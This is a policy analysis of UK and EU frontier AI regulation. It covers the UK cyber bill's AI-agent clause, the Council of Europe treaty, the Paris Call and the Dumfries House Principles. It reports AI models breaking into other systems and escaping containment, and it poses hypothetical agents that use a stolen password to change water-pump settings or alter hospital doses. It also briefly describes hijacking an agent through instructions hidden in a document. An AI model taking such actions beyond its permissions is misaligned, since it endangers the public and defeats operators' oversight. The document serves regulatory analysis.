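Six days after Burnham's appearance, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a different reason for not legislating. He told the BBC that legislation would be a problem if Britain then "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release and said no country could pass such a law on its own. He also argued that Britain had limited influence because frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

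The claim about access can mean either that British customers might get new products late or not at all, or that AISI might lose the chance to test models before release.

For products, the best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's US release with its release in the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

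| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 15% | about 26% |
| Delay to the model ranked most capable at the time | None | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus |

Regulation seems to have been the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, so Reynolds is right that rules can keep products away. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) uses the 7% and 11% figures to argue that "regulatory friction" is already a problem for a country that depends on foreign models.

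But the regulation responsible was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, and *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the same. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to the EU's stricter enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. If that is correct, how regulators apply a testing law could matter as much as whether there is one. Developers could plan for a test with a fixed deadline and published criteria much more easily than for an open-ended one.

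The study has limits that matter for Reynolds's argument. Its data cover only the first ten months of the AI Act's model rules, before the Commission could enforce them, so it could not measure the effect of a fully enforced testing regime. The researchers also had to infer companies' motives from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame regulation when its product is not ready. The percentages count a minor update the same as a major new model. The sample leaves out other developers, including the Chinese companies that publish many open-weight models.

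A British testing law could still delay launches in Britain. If AISI needed several weeks to test each model, a company might launch in the United States first and in Britain after the tests. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a company willing to meet European requirements might decide that a separate British process was not worth the trouble. A law that accepted the results of tests done for another government would reduce this risk.

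Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to Constantin, who cites The Guardian. Companies now cooperate by choice, and they could withdraw in protest while a bill was going through Parliament. Yet AISI temporarily lost access to some American models in autumn 2026 at the White House's request, when Britain had no such law. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

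Reynolds also said that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Britain is in a stronger position than this suggests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and every major American developer sells to British customers. In October the government proposed powers over foreign developers whose models are used by essential services, so it evidently thinks some risk to Britain's access to models is worth taking.

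Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Legally he is right, and the EU already applies its rules to foreign companies on the same basis. His committee accepts that the developers of most leading models are outside Britain's jurisdiction, but concludes that Britain should regulate what it can. A condition on sale could give AISI a right to test a model before British customers get it. Such a condition would do much less about a dangerous model that an American company used only in its own laboratory, which is one of the gaps the committee wants to close. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called that week for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds opposed a British legal duty to allow testing, but did not reject testing itself.

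## The UK clause on AI agents in essential services

The British government had no frontier AI bill in autumn 2026, but its cybersecurity bill was going through the House of Lords. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The Lords agreed to it a week later. The new clause would let ministers write rules for investigating cases in which an essential service, such as a water company, may have lost control of an agent.

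### Whom the cybersecurity rules cover

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, Britain's only cross-sector cybersecurity rules. The 2018 rules cover large operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. These organisations must take proportionate steps to secure their systems and must report serious incidents to a regulator.

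Ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, according to the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It extends the rules to large data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and medium-sized and large managed service providers, which run IT for other organisations. In the Lords debate of 14 July 2026, published by Westminster Brief, the minister said that managed service providers have deep access to their customers' systems, which makes them attractive to attackers. *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, notes that these companies are in scope if they provide the relevant services in the UK, even if based elsewhere.

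Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers" and make them follow cybersecurity rules. Under the bill as introduced, a regulator can designate a company only if it supplies a regulated organisation directly and relies on its own network and information systems to do so. An incident in those systems must also be able to disrupt the regulated service in a way that significantly affects the economy or daily life.

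### How AI got into the bill

The first attempts to add AI to the bill came from outside the government. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman on technology, proposed requiring organisations that report an incident to say whether it involved a new kind of failure in an autonomous or adaptive AI system. His amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), would also have covered failures that somebody had prevented or limited. The minister resisted the amendment.

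In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services. In a note published by UK Parliament, they describe this as a way to find out whether the bill already covered generative models, including agents. Lord Clement-Jones also tabled an amendment that mentioned standards, inspection and enforcement powers for AISI.

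The government changed its position after the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could better protect essential services against AI cyberattacks and loss of control. He gave three examples: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing risks from AI across organisations, and ensuring that people understood AI incidents well enough to prevent more of them. The first is close to what Spencer had asked for eight months earlier. The public record therefore links the clause to parliamentarians and the incidents more clearly than to any company's request.

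### What the clause allows

The clause applies when a system is compromised and the cause may be a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. Investigators would not have to prove in advance that the agent was responsible. This is reasonable, because they may need the agent's logs to find out. But an ordinary software fault could then lead to an AI investigation if an agent had access to the same system.

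Ministers could then make regulations that provide for inspections, tests, demands for evidence, and penalties. The clause itself imposes none of these. Even if the bill became law, a water company would have no new duties under the clause until ministers made the regulations.

The regulations will also have to define the main terms, which could change the scope of the clause considerably. A program that adjusts pumps by a fixed formula acts without supervision, but few people would call it an AI agent. A chatbot that can send emails and edit files probably is one. An engineer can also have control of an agent without oversight of it, if they can switch it off at any moment but have no idea what it has been doing for the past hour.

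Hijacked agents are another difficult case. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, and an agent that reads the document may follow them. The company has then lost control of its agent, but a person has taken control, as in an ordinary cyberattack. If the regulations excluded such cases, investigators might have to work out who was in control before they knew whether they had the power to investigate.

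It is also unclear whether near misses are covered. If an agent tries to get into a restricted system and a password stops it, there may have been no compromise. Narayan wanted organisations to report near misses, which would require the regulations or another part of the regime to cover failed attempts explicitly.

### Example: an agent at a water company

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to plan when its pumps run. The company has told the agent to suggest changes and wait for an engineer to approve them. One night the agent finds an employee's stored password, logs in to the control system and changes the pump settings itself. Water pressure drops across a town for two hours before an engineer notices and restores the settings.

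The water company must report the incident because it serves at least 200,000 people, the threshold for water suppliers under the 2018 rules. Under the bill, it would have 24 hours from becoming aware of the incident to send its regulator a short notice identifying the company, the service and the incident, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A fuller report would be due within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, would receive both.

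The company might still have had to report the incident if the engineer had noticed before the pressure dropped, because the bill extends reporting to significant incidents that affect the security of a system without immediately disrupting the service. This part of the bill doesn't depend on the AI clause, and it would cover some of the near misses that concern Narayan.

The bill's new duty to inform customers covers only digital services, managed service providers and data centres, so it would not require the water company to notify households. If a managed service provider ran the agent, that provider might have to file its own report with the Information Commissioner. It would then have to identify the customers probably harmed by the incident, including the water company, and keep them informed.

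Once ministers had made regulations under the AI clause, investigators could inspect the water company, ask for the agent's logs and require tests to see whether the agent would do it again. They might ask why the agent could read a stored password and why nobody noticed the change for two hours. These questions concern the water company's own security, and the company could answer most of them without the developer's help.

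Investigators might need the developer to explain why the model ignored its instructions. Whether a regulator could designate the developer as a critical supplier would depend largely on how the water company got the model:

| How the water company gets the model | Could a regulator designate the developer? |
|---|---|
| Buys access directly from the developer | Yes, if an incident in the developer's systems could seriously disrupt the water supply |
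| Uses a regulated managed service provider that buys access from the developer | Possibly, because the developer directly supplies a regulated company |
| Buys software from an unregulated firm that uses the model | Probably not, because the developer does not directly supply a regulated company |
| Downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers | Probably not, because the water company does not rely on the developer's systems |

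Even in the first case, the test for designation fits the incident poorly, because it concerns failures in the supplier's systems, such as a cyberattack on the developer's servers. Here the servers may have worked perfectly while the model made a bad decision.

The water company could also impose duties on the developer by contract. The UK government has promised regulations to clarify how organisations must manage cyber risks from their suppliers, giving contractual requirements, security checks and continuity plans as examples. A water company could then insist that a developer keep logs and help with investigations. But a single water company has little bargaining power over a developer the size of Google, which may offer every customer the same terms.

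### Do the powers extend to foreign developers?

Smith argued on 24 October that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". She read it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. If an energy company used a model, or built on an open-weight one, both the model and its developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. The government said in its factsheet of 3 November that the clause was not a general framework for AI.

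Smith is right that the powers could extend abroad. The rest of the bill already applies to foreign companies that provide regulated services in Britain, and a rule that exempted foreign AI suppliers would miss the developers of most leading models. But a regulator has to designate a developer as a critical supplier, even if an energy company already uses its model. Smith's open-weight example is the weakest, because someone who publishes a model for anyone to download may not know that a British energy company is using it.

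The government's description of what triggers the clause is accurate. A companion chatbot that harms its users, or a hiring tool that discriminates, would not normally lead to an investigation, because neither compromises a regulated system. The clause also does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory, as happened before the break-in at Hugging Face, the clause would probably not apply unless the agent compromised a system that the British rules cover.

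The description is less reassuring about what ministers could require once the clause applies. If regulations made a developer test its model after an incident at a water company, the developer would probably change the model for all its customers, since it could hardly limit the changes to water companies. A rule for a few essential services could therefore affect a general-purpose product. How far ministers mean to go will not be clear until the regulations are published.

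Enforcement abroad would be harder than Smith's account implies. A regulator can inspect a control room in Birmingham, but to get evidence held in San Francisco it would need the developer's cooperation or help from American authorities. The government has also proposed that Britain share information under the bill only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The alliance includes the United States, so British regulators could still exchange information with American agencies about an American developer.

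Smith also warned that Britain depends on foreign models to defend itself, since AI can find and fix weaknesses as fast as attackers look for them. Narayan reported that two government pilot programmes had used AI in this way, finding and addressing 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. If a developer kept its best model out of Britain to avoid inspection, essential services could lose some protection. However, these powers would apply after an incident, so they would give a developer less reason to delay a launch than a compulsory test before release would.

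### Late scrutiny and a later consultation

Smith's complaint that the clause received too little scrutiny is stronger. The government tabled it at the last main stage for amendments in the Lords, one week before the vote. She expected that day to be the only real chance for either House to examine it. MPs got another chance on 24 November, when they considered the Lords amendments, but neither House had examined the clause in committee.

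The regulations may get even less scrutiny, because Parliament can normally only approve or reject regulations, not change their wording. Peers had already worried about how much the bill left to ministers. In the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing a power for ministers to change the consultation and scrutiny requirements for a code of practice under the bill, in response to a recommendation from a Lords committee that checks such powers.

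Companies will have their main chance to influence the rules after Parliament votes on the clause. Telecompaper reports that the government will consult industry on the regulations, and Narayan promised to discuss proposals with technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The definitions and duties are not yet settled, so companies can affect the substance of the policy.

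Operators and AI developers are unlikely to agree. A water company would want the developer to supply logs, explain failures and pay for tests. The developer would probably reply that the water company chose what the agent could access. Google and Microsoft made a similar argument during the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Developers may get more duties if ministers listen mainly to operators than if AI companies dominate the consultation.

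### Proposals for an emergency shutdown

The clause lists powers to investigate incidents and penalise companies. Some parliamentarians also wanted a power to switch systems off. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, set out when an emergency would exist. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of a relevant system, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means". This is broader than the government's clause because it would cover a criminal using AI to attack a hospital as well as an agent acting against its instructions.

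The bill left the Commons in June, and peers took up the idea in the Lords. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that they had called for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems.

Such a switch would work best if the dangerous system ran in a British data centre, where officials could have it disconnected within minutes. The shutdown could also disrupt other essential services that used the same model. If the model ran abroad, Britain could cut off its own users' access but could not stop the model itself. No switch could shut down every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

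The bill as introduced already gives ministers a narrower power. Where national security is at risk, they can direct a regulated organisation to take specific steps, such as isolating a high-risk system. They could probably order the water company to disconnect its agent. They could not make a developer withdraw the model from everyone else unless the developer was also a regulated company, and even then the order would have to be proportionate.

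Kelly objects in the headline that a shutdown power deals with only half the problem, because British firms would still rely on foreign technology. MPs had considered that dependence in June, when they voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a government strategy on digital sovereignty, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

In its November report, published three weeks after the Lords agreed to the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new AI laws would work together.

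In early December the bill was still not law. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' latest amendments on 7 December. Ministers cannot use the clause to make regulations until the bill receives royal assent.

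## The Council of Europe treaty and the declarations of 2026

In September 2024 Britain and the EU signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The treaty binds the countries that ratify it, but lets each decide how to deal with private companies. Companies took a direct part in two later texts, the Paris Call of November 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, neither of which is legally binding.

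### What the treaty requires of governments

The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It has no compute threshold and no special category for frontier models. Governments that ratify it must follow principles including human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. They must also protect democratic processes and the independence of the courts.

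The treaty's more specific duties concern the people a system affects. If a city uses AI to decide which claims for housing support look fraudulent, for example, the government must ensure that somebody documents how the system works and how the city uses it. A person whose claim the city rejects must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision, and must have an authority to complain to. Someone must also assess the system's risks, where appropriate by testing it before its first use, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The treaty itself doesn't ban any uses of AI, but governments must consider whether some need a moratorium or a ban.

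A government does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The treaty does not define national security, so a government could try to use the exemption for a system such as police surveillance, and no international inspector could overrule it.

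The countries that have ratified the treaty meet in a Conference of the Parties to discuss how it is working. Each must have an independent oversight body at home and must report to the Conference within two years of joining and at regular intervals after that. The Conference can make recommendations but cannot fine a government or a company, and countries are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. The European Court of Human Rights does not enforce the treaty, but it hears complaints against governments under the older European Convention on Human Rights, which may still help someone harmed by a public body's use of AI.

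### The dispute over private companies

The negotiations began in 2022 and included the EU and 11 countries from outside the Council of Europe, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The United States wanted the treaty to apply only to public bodies unless a country chose to include companies. According to press reports at the time, Britain, Canada and Israel took the same position. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted to keep companies in the treaty. The EU was about to regulate them under the AI Act anyway, so a broad treaty would have been only a small extra burden.

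Article 3 of the final text is a compromise. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so the city in the example cannot avoid it by hiring a contractor to run the fraud system. For other private activity, governments must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

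If a private landlord used similar software to choose tenants, one country might therefore give rejected applicants the same rights as people dealing with the city, while another might rely on its existing housing law. Because the treaty sets no minimum for "other appropriate measures", a government that relied mainly on companies' voluntary promises could argue that these were enough, and the Conference of the Parties could do little more than disagree. According to the explanatory report published with the treaty, such countries are expected to develop their approach over time.

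The evidence that companies caused this outcome is only circumstantial. Most of the largest AI developers are American, and the American proposal would have spared them new international duties. But the US government had its own reasons to resist, since a treaty that regulates private business can require new legislation from Congress. No company paper on Article 3 has surfaced, so none can be compared with the drafts.

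The negotiating process makes such evidence harder to find. Representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend the main committee as observers. But in January 2023 Euractiv reported that the United States had secured a drafting group open only to governments, because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. This excluded industry observers as well as campaigners. A company with good contacts in Washington could still make its case there, whereas most human rights groups had no government arguing for what they wanted.

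Civil society organisations and academics objected in open letters before the talks ended, calling for the same rules for companies and public bodies and no blanket exemption for national security. After the treaty opened for signature, Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had taken part in the process, told Reuters that governments had "watered down" the text into broad principles.

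The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had made a similar complaint in April 2024. It regretted the weaker rules for private companies and urged member countries to declare that they would apply the treaty to companies in full. The Assembly can only advise on treaties. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopted the text in May and still let each country choose whether to do so.

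### Signatures and ratification

Ten parties signed on the first day, 5 September 2024: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March. The countries that had resisted duties for companies were therefore willing to sign once the treaty gave them a choice. Their willingness is the best argument for the compromise, although the American signature came from the Biden administration and is weak evidence of its successor's intentions.

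Signing the treaty shows an intention to join, but only ratification makes it binding. The treaty enters into force about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In mid-2025 no party had ratified it, so it was not in force. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office publishes the current list of signatures and ratifications.

If Britain ratifies the treaty, it will have to state how it intends to deal with private companies. It could point to existing laws on discrimination, data protection and consumer rights, without passing a frontier AI bill.

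### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted a meeting on AI with about 50 participants, most of them by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. That evening the Élysée published the resulting declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text does not name its drafters and is presented as a joint commitment by policymakers, researchers and developers.

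The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI and Domyn. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero.

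It is less clear whether Britain signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government the next day, adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone to the countries and omits Sakana AI from the companies. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, so Britain may have joined after Canada published its list, but the Dutch page dates all the signatures to 9 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham joined the call, offered AISI's expertise and described his plans for the G20, but it does not mention signing anything.

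The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and a public repository of methods and results. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and accepted that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. Most of the promises that affect developers come with a qualification:

| What the text asks of developers | Qualification |
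|---|---|
| Follow rigorous safety standards throughout a model's life | The standards are those that national authorities set or recognise |
| Support testing by independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practice |
| Be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only operations within the developer's control |
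| Share information on serious incidents and warning signs | Signatories "recognize the value" of doing so and will explore whether they need a new mechanism |
| Publish the results of evaluations | Only findings that are not sensitive |

The effect of the first promise depends on where a company operates. In Britain, it adds very little until the government sets compulsory safety standards for frontier models.

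The shutdown commitment is more concrete and covers unreleased models, which matters after the summer's escapes from testing. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people stripping safeguards from open-weight models but also say they want to preserve the benefits of open development. Several of them, including Mistral and Hugging Face, publish or host open models, so this balance suits them. It also suits the French government, which has backed Mistral before, but no published draft shows who proposed the wording.

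The text was still changing on the day. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, while the French and Dutch versions add "verification". The addition is small, but it matters because voluntary agreements tend to lack checks on what companies report. None of the three governments explains the difference.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Germany is missing from both lists of countries. Google's absence is harder to interpret than Meta's, because Google had already signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits signatories to much more, whereas Meta had refused. Seven of the ten companies on the Canadian list had also signed the whole Code, so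 for their most capable models the Paris Call mostly repeats promises they had already made in more detail.

The declaration sets no deadlines, no shared limits on risk and no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, and it gives nobody the job of checking. In Stanciuc's report, the French safety group CeSIA complains that the declaration cannot be enforced. The Paris Call refers to the Seoul commitments as a foundation but does not repeat the promise companies made in Seoul to stop if they could not control the risks.

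### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises discussions on international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026. They began with a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles III hosted in September at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity. The principles are not British government policy, but ministers also used that meeting to discuss AISI's access to models, which may be one reason people confuse them with official policy. LaCasse credits them to the UK in the headline *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

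According to The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the text developed through confidential discussions after the September meeting. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. LaCasse reports that the foundation drafted the text, while the foundation describes its role as facilitating the discussions.

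The ten principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress that should serve people and the environment. They include "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, new opportunities in work and education, and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Humans should also remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

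It would be difficult to show that a company had broken a principle as general as prudence. A developer that delayed a model for a week of extra tests and one that delayed it for six months could both call themselves prudent. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers now had to put them into practice. In his view, this includes making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and being able to intervene when something goes wrong.

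The foundation says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that they create no law and carry no penalties, but that people could later quote them back at the companies. PauseAI UK's use of the Seoul commitments against Google showed that this has some value, but the Seoul text contained more specific promises.

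It is unclear which companies committed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the foundation's announcement mentions only people who contributed and includes no list of signatures. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said that his company welcomed the principles, which is weaker than agreeing to be bound by them. The announcement does not mention Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, but it refers to unnamed "other major technology companies", so it does not show which companies stayed out.

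Companies had more direct access to this text than to the treaty, because their staff took part in the discussions that produced it. Those discussions were confidential, and the foundation has published no drafts. The description of AI as an engine of progress would please a developer, but outsiders cannot tell whether a developer suggested it or what the other participants wanted and failed to get.

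## Scope and enforcement compared

The EU's binding rules for frontier AI apply to the companies that develop the models. In Britain, the closest thing to a binding rule is the AI clause in the cybersecurity bill, which mainly concerns organisations that use AI in essential services. AISI tests frontier models, but only when developers agree.

The table leaves out the EU's high-risk rules, most of which start in December 2027 or August 2028. It also leaves out the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles, which nobody can enforce.

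| | EU AI Act: model rules | EU Code of Practice | UK: AISI testing and company promises | UK cyber bill, including the AI clause | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | None | Binding if passed; the AI clause also needs regulations | Binds governments that ratify it, once in force |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for the most capable | Providers that sign | Developers that agree | Operators of essential services, digital services and some suppliers | Public bodies in full; other companies as each country decides |
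| Risks | Systemic risks | Four compulsory risks, plus others the company identifies | Mainly national security and crime; also loss of control | Compromised systems, including through loss of control of an agent | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Duties before release | Notify, document, test, reduce risks | Framework, outside tests, model report | Assess risks and publish a framework, if the company promised to | None | Governments must have somebody assess a system's risks before its first use |
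| Duties after release | Keep reducing risks, protect the model from theft | Monitor the model, update the report | Report publicly on capabilities, if promised | Secure systems | Continued monitoring, and a way for people to complain |
| Access for testing | The Commission can compel it | Free access for independent evaluators after release | By agreement | Regulations could require tests after an incident | No international inspectors |
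| Incident reporting | Without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days | No legal duty | First notice within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 | None to an international body |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | Only through the Act | None | Ministers can direct regulated organisations where national security is at risk | Governments must consider bans and moratoriums |
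| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Only through the Act | None | As introduced, £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches; AI penalties left to regulations | None |
| Status, early December 2026 | Enforceable since August; no fines announced | 21 companies have signed all of it | Testing new models again after the autumn interruption | Still in Parliament | Signed by the UK and the EU in 2024 |

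### An example: training and internal use

Suppose an American company that has signed the whole Code of Practice learns on 1 January 2027 that a training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. None of its earlier models passed that threshold. Training ends on 1 March, and staff use the model internally until the company releases it in the EU and the UK on 1 June.

Under the AI Act, the company must notify the Commission by 15 January, while it is still training the model. The European Commission confirms that the duty begins when a provider knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. If the company notifies on that day, it has until 12 February under the Code to finish its safety framework and until 19 February to send the AI Office a copy. By then the AI Office can ask questions, although it has not yet received a full account of the model.

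No British law requires the company to tell anyone about the training run. AISI will hear about the model only if the company chooses to tell it. The cyber clause does not apply because no essential service is involved, and the treaty generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use.

The three months of internal use are harder to classify under EU law. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes the Act's exclusion for research and development, which the company could rely on if engineers used the new model only to write code for its successor. But if the model starts running the security of a cloud service with European customers in March, the Commission's guidelines would probably treat it as already on the market, and the duties that come with release would begin that month.

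The company makes this judgment first, and the AI Office may not know enough to challenge it. The Office could send a formal request for information about how staff use the model, while AISI could only ask for it. In 2026, the American government asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

### The release

Before 1 June, the company must appoint a representative in the EU, adopt a copyright policy and prepare its technical documentation and summary of training data. Under the Code, independent evaluators must test the model unless the company cannot find qualified ones. The company must send the AI Office its model report by 1 June, or by 22 June with the longest permitted delay. It doesn't need the office's approval to go ahead.

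Christoph thinks more companies might sign the Code if the AI Office visibly asked less of those that had.

In the UK, the company can start selling the model on 1 June without telling the government. If it has given AISI access, the institute may have spent weeks testing the model with its safeguards off. If both AISI and the AI Office conclude that the model too often exceeds the limits on what it is allowed to do, AISI can only press the company to fix the problem. The Commission can order a fix and, if necessary, restrict the model, which could make it unavailable in the EU while it is still on sale in the UK.

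### The hospital

A software firm uses the model to build an agent that orders medicines for hospitals. One night in October 2027, the agent enters a hospital's prescribing system without permission and changes several doses. A patient dies before staff notice the changes.

If the hospital is in Lyon, the developer has ten days from learning of the model's role to send the AI Office a first report under the Code. The Commission can then investigate the model, order safeguards, and fine the developer if it broke the Act. The hospital has separate duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, including healthcare.

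The software firm has fewer duties under the AI Act than the developer. An agent that orders stock is probably not a high-risk system, since it is not used for any of the Act's listed sensitive purposes and is not a safety component of a regulated product. Even if the agent were a medical device, the Act's high-risk duties for products would not apply until August 2028.

If the hospital is in Leeds and the cyber bill is in force by then, the hospital must notify its regulator within 24 hours. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that the government has also broadened the test for which incidents organisations must report. If ministers have made regulations under the AI clause, investigators may be able to inspect the hospital, get the agent's logs and require tests.

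The developer would probably remain outside the British rules because it supplies the software firm, not the hospital. A regulator might designate the software firm as a critical supplier, but this would not give anyone the power to withdraw the model from other British customers.

*UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments that the government published in August. They would give ministers another way to intervene, by letting them order organisations in critical sectors, including health, to stop buying from a supplier or to disable its products. The public might learn that a hospital had received an order but not which supplier it concerned. Britain used a similar power to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks.

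The proposed power fits the Leeds case poorly. It requires national security grounds, and the government presented it mainly as protection against suppliers with ties to hostile states. The Leeds agent came from an ordinary software firm and simply malfunctioned. Howse reports that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Those powers could come closer to the Commission's, but they too would depend on a national security threat.

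Someone would also have to coordinate the response to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government was still developing its plans for such incidents with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and others.

The AI Office might investigate even if the death was in Leeds, because the model would also be on sale in the EU and the same failure could happen in a hospital there. When the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, it asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment. Britain could therefore benefit from an EU investigation but would have no right to direct it or see the results.

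If the treaty bound both France and the United Kingdom, each would have to ensure that the agent's risks were assessed before a public hospital first used it, and that the patient's family could complain to an authority. If the hospital were private and not acting for a public body, the family's position would depend on how the country had chosen to deal with companies.

### Duties on developers and duties on operators

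In the example, the model exceeded its limits, and the hospital left its prescribing system open to an agent that had no need to use it. The developer could protect every customer at once by correcting the model, but it may never have seen the hospital's network. The hospital cannot retrain the model, but it can close off its own system within an hour.

EU law deals with both problems, although it places few AI duties on the software firm between the developer and the hospital. The planned British rules mainly deal with the hospital's part. They would cover many organisations that the EU's model rules do not, and would still apply if the agent ran on a model far below the compute threshold. But if ten British hospitals used the same faulty model through different software firms, investigators might have to examine ten networks and still be unable to make the developer fix the fault.

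### Which approach gives better oversight?

Researchers disagree about whether the British or the European approach works better, partly because some look at the quality of testing and others at what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an August 2026 article from the Washington think tank CEPA, says AISI is ahead of other government institutes. It argues that such institutes can contribute something companies cannot, because they have access to national security information. An official who knows how a hostile group makes a weapon can judge whether a model's answer would help the group. The article also warns that companies could face a confusing mix of tests if each government develops its own standards.

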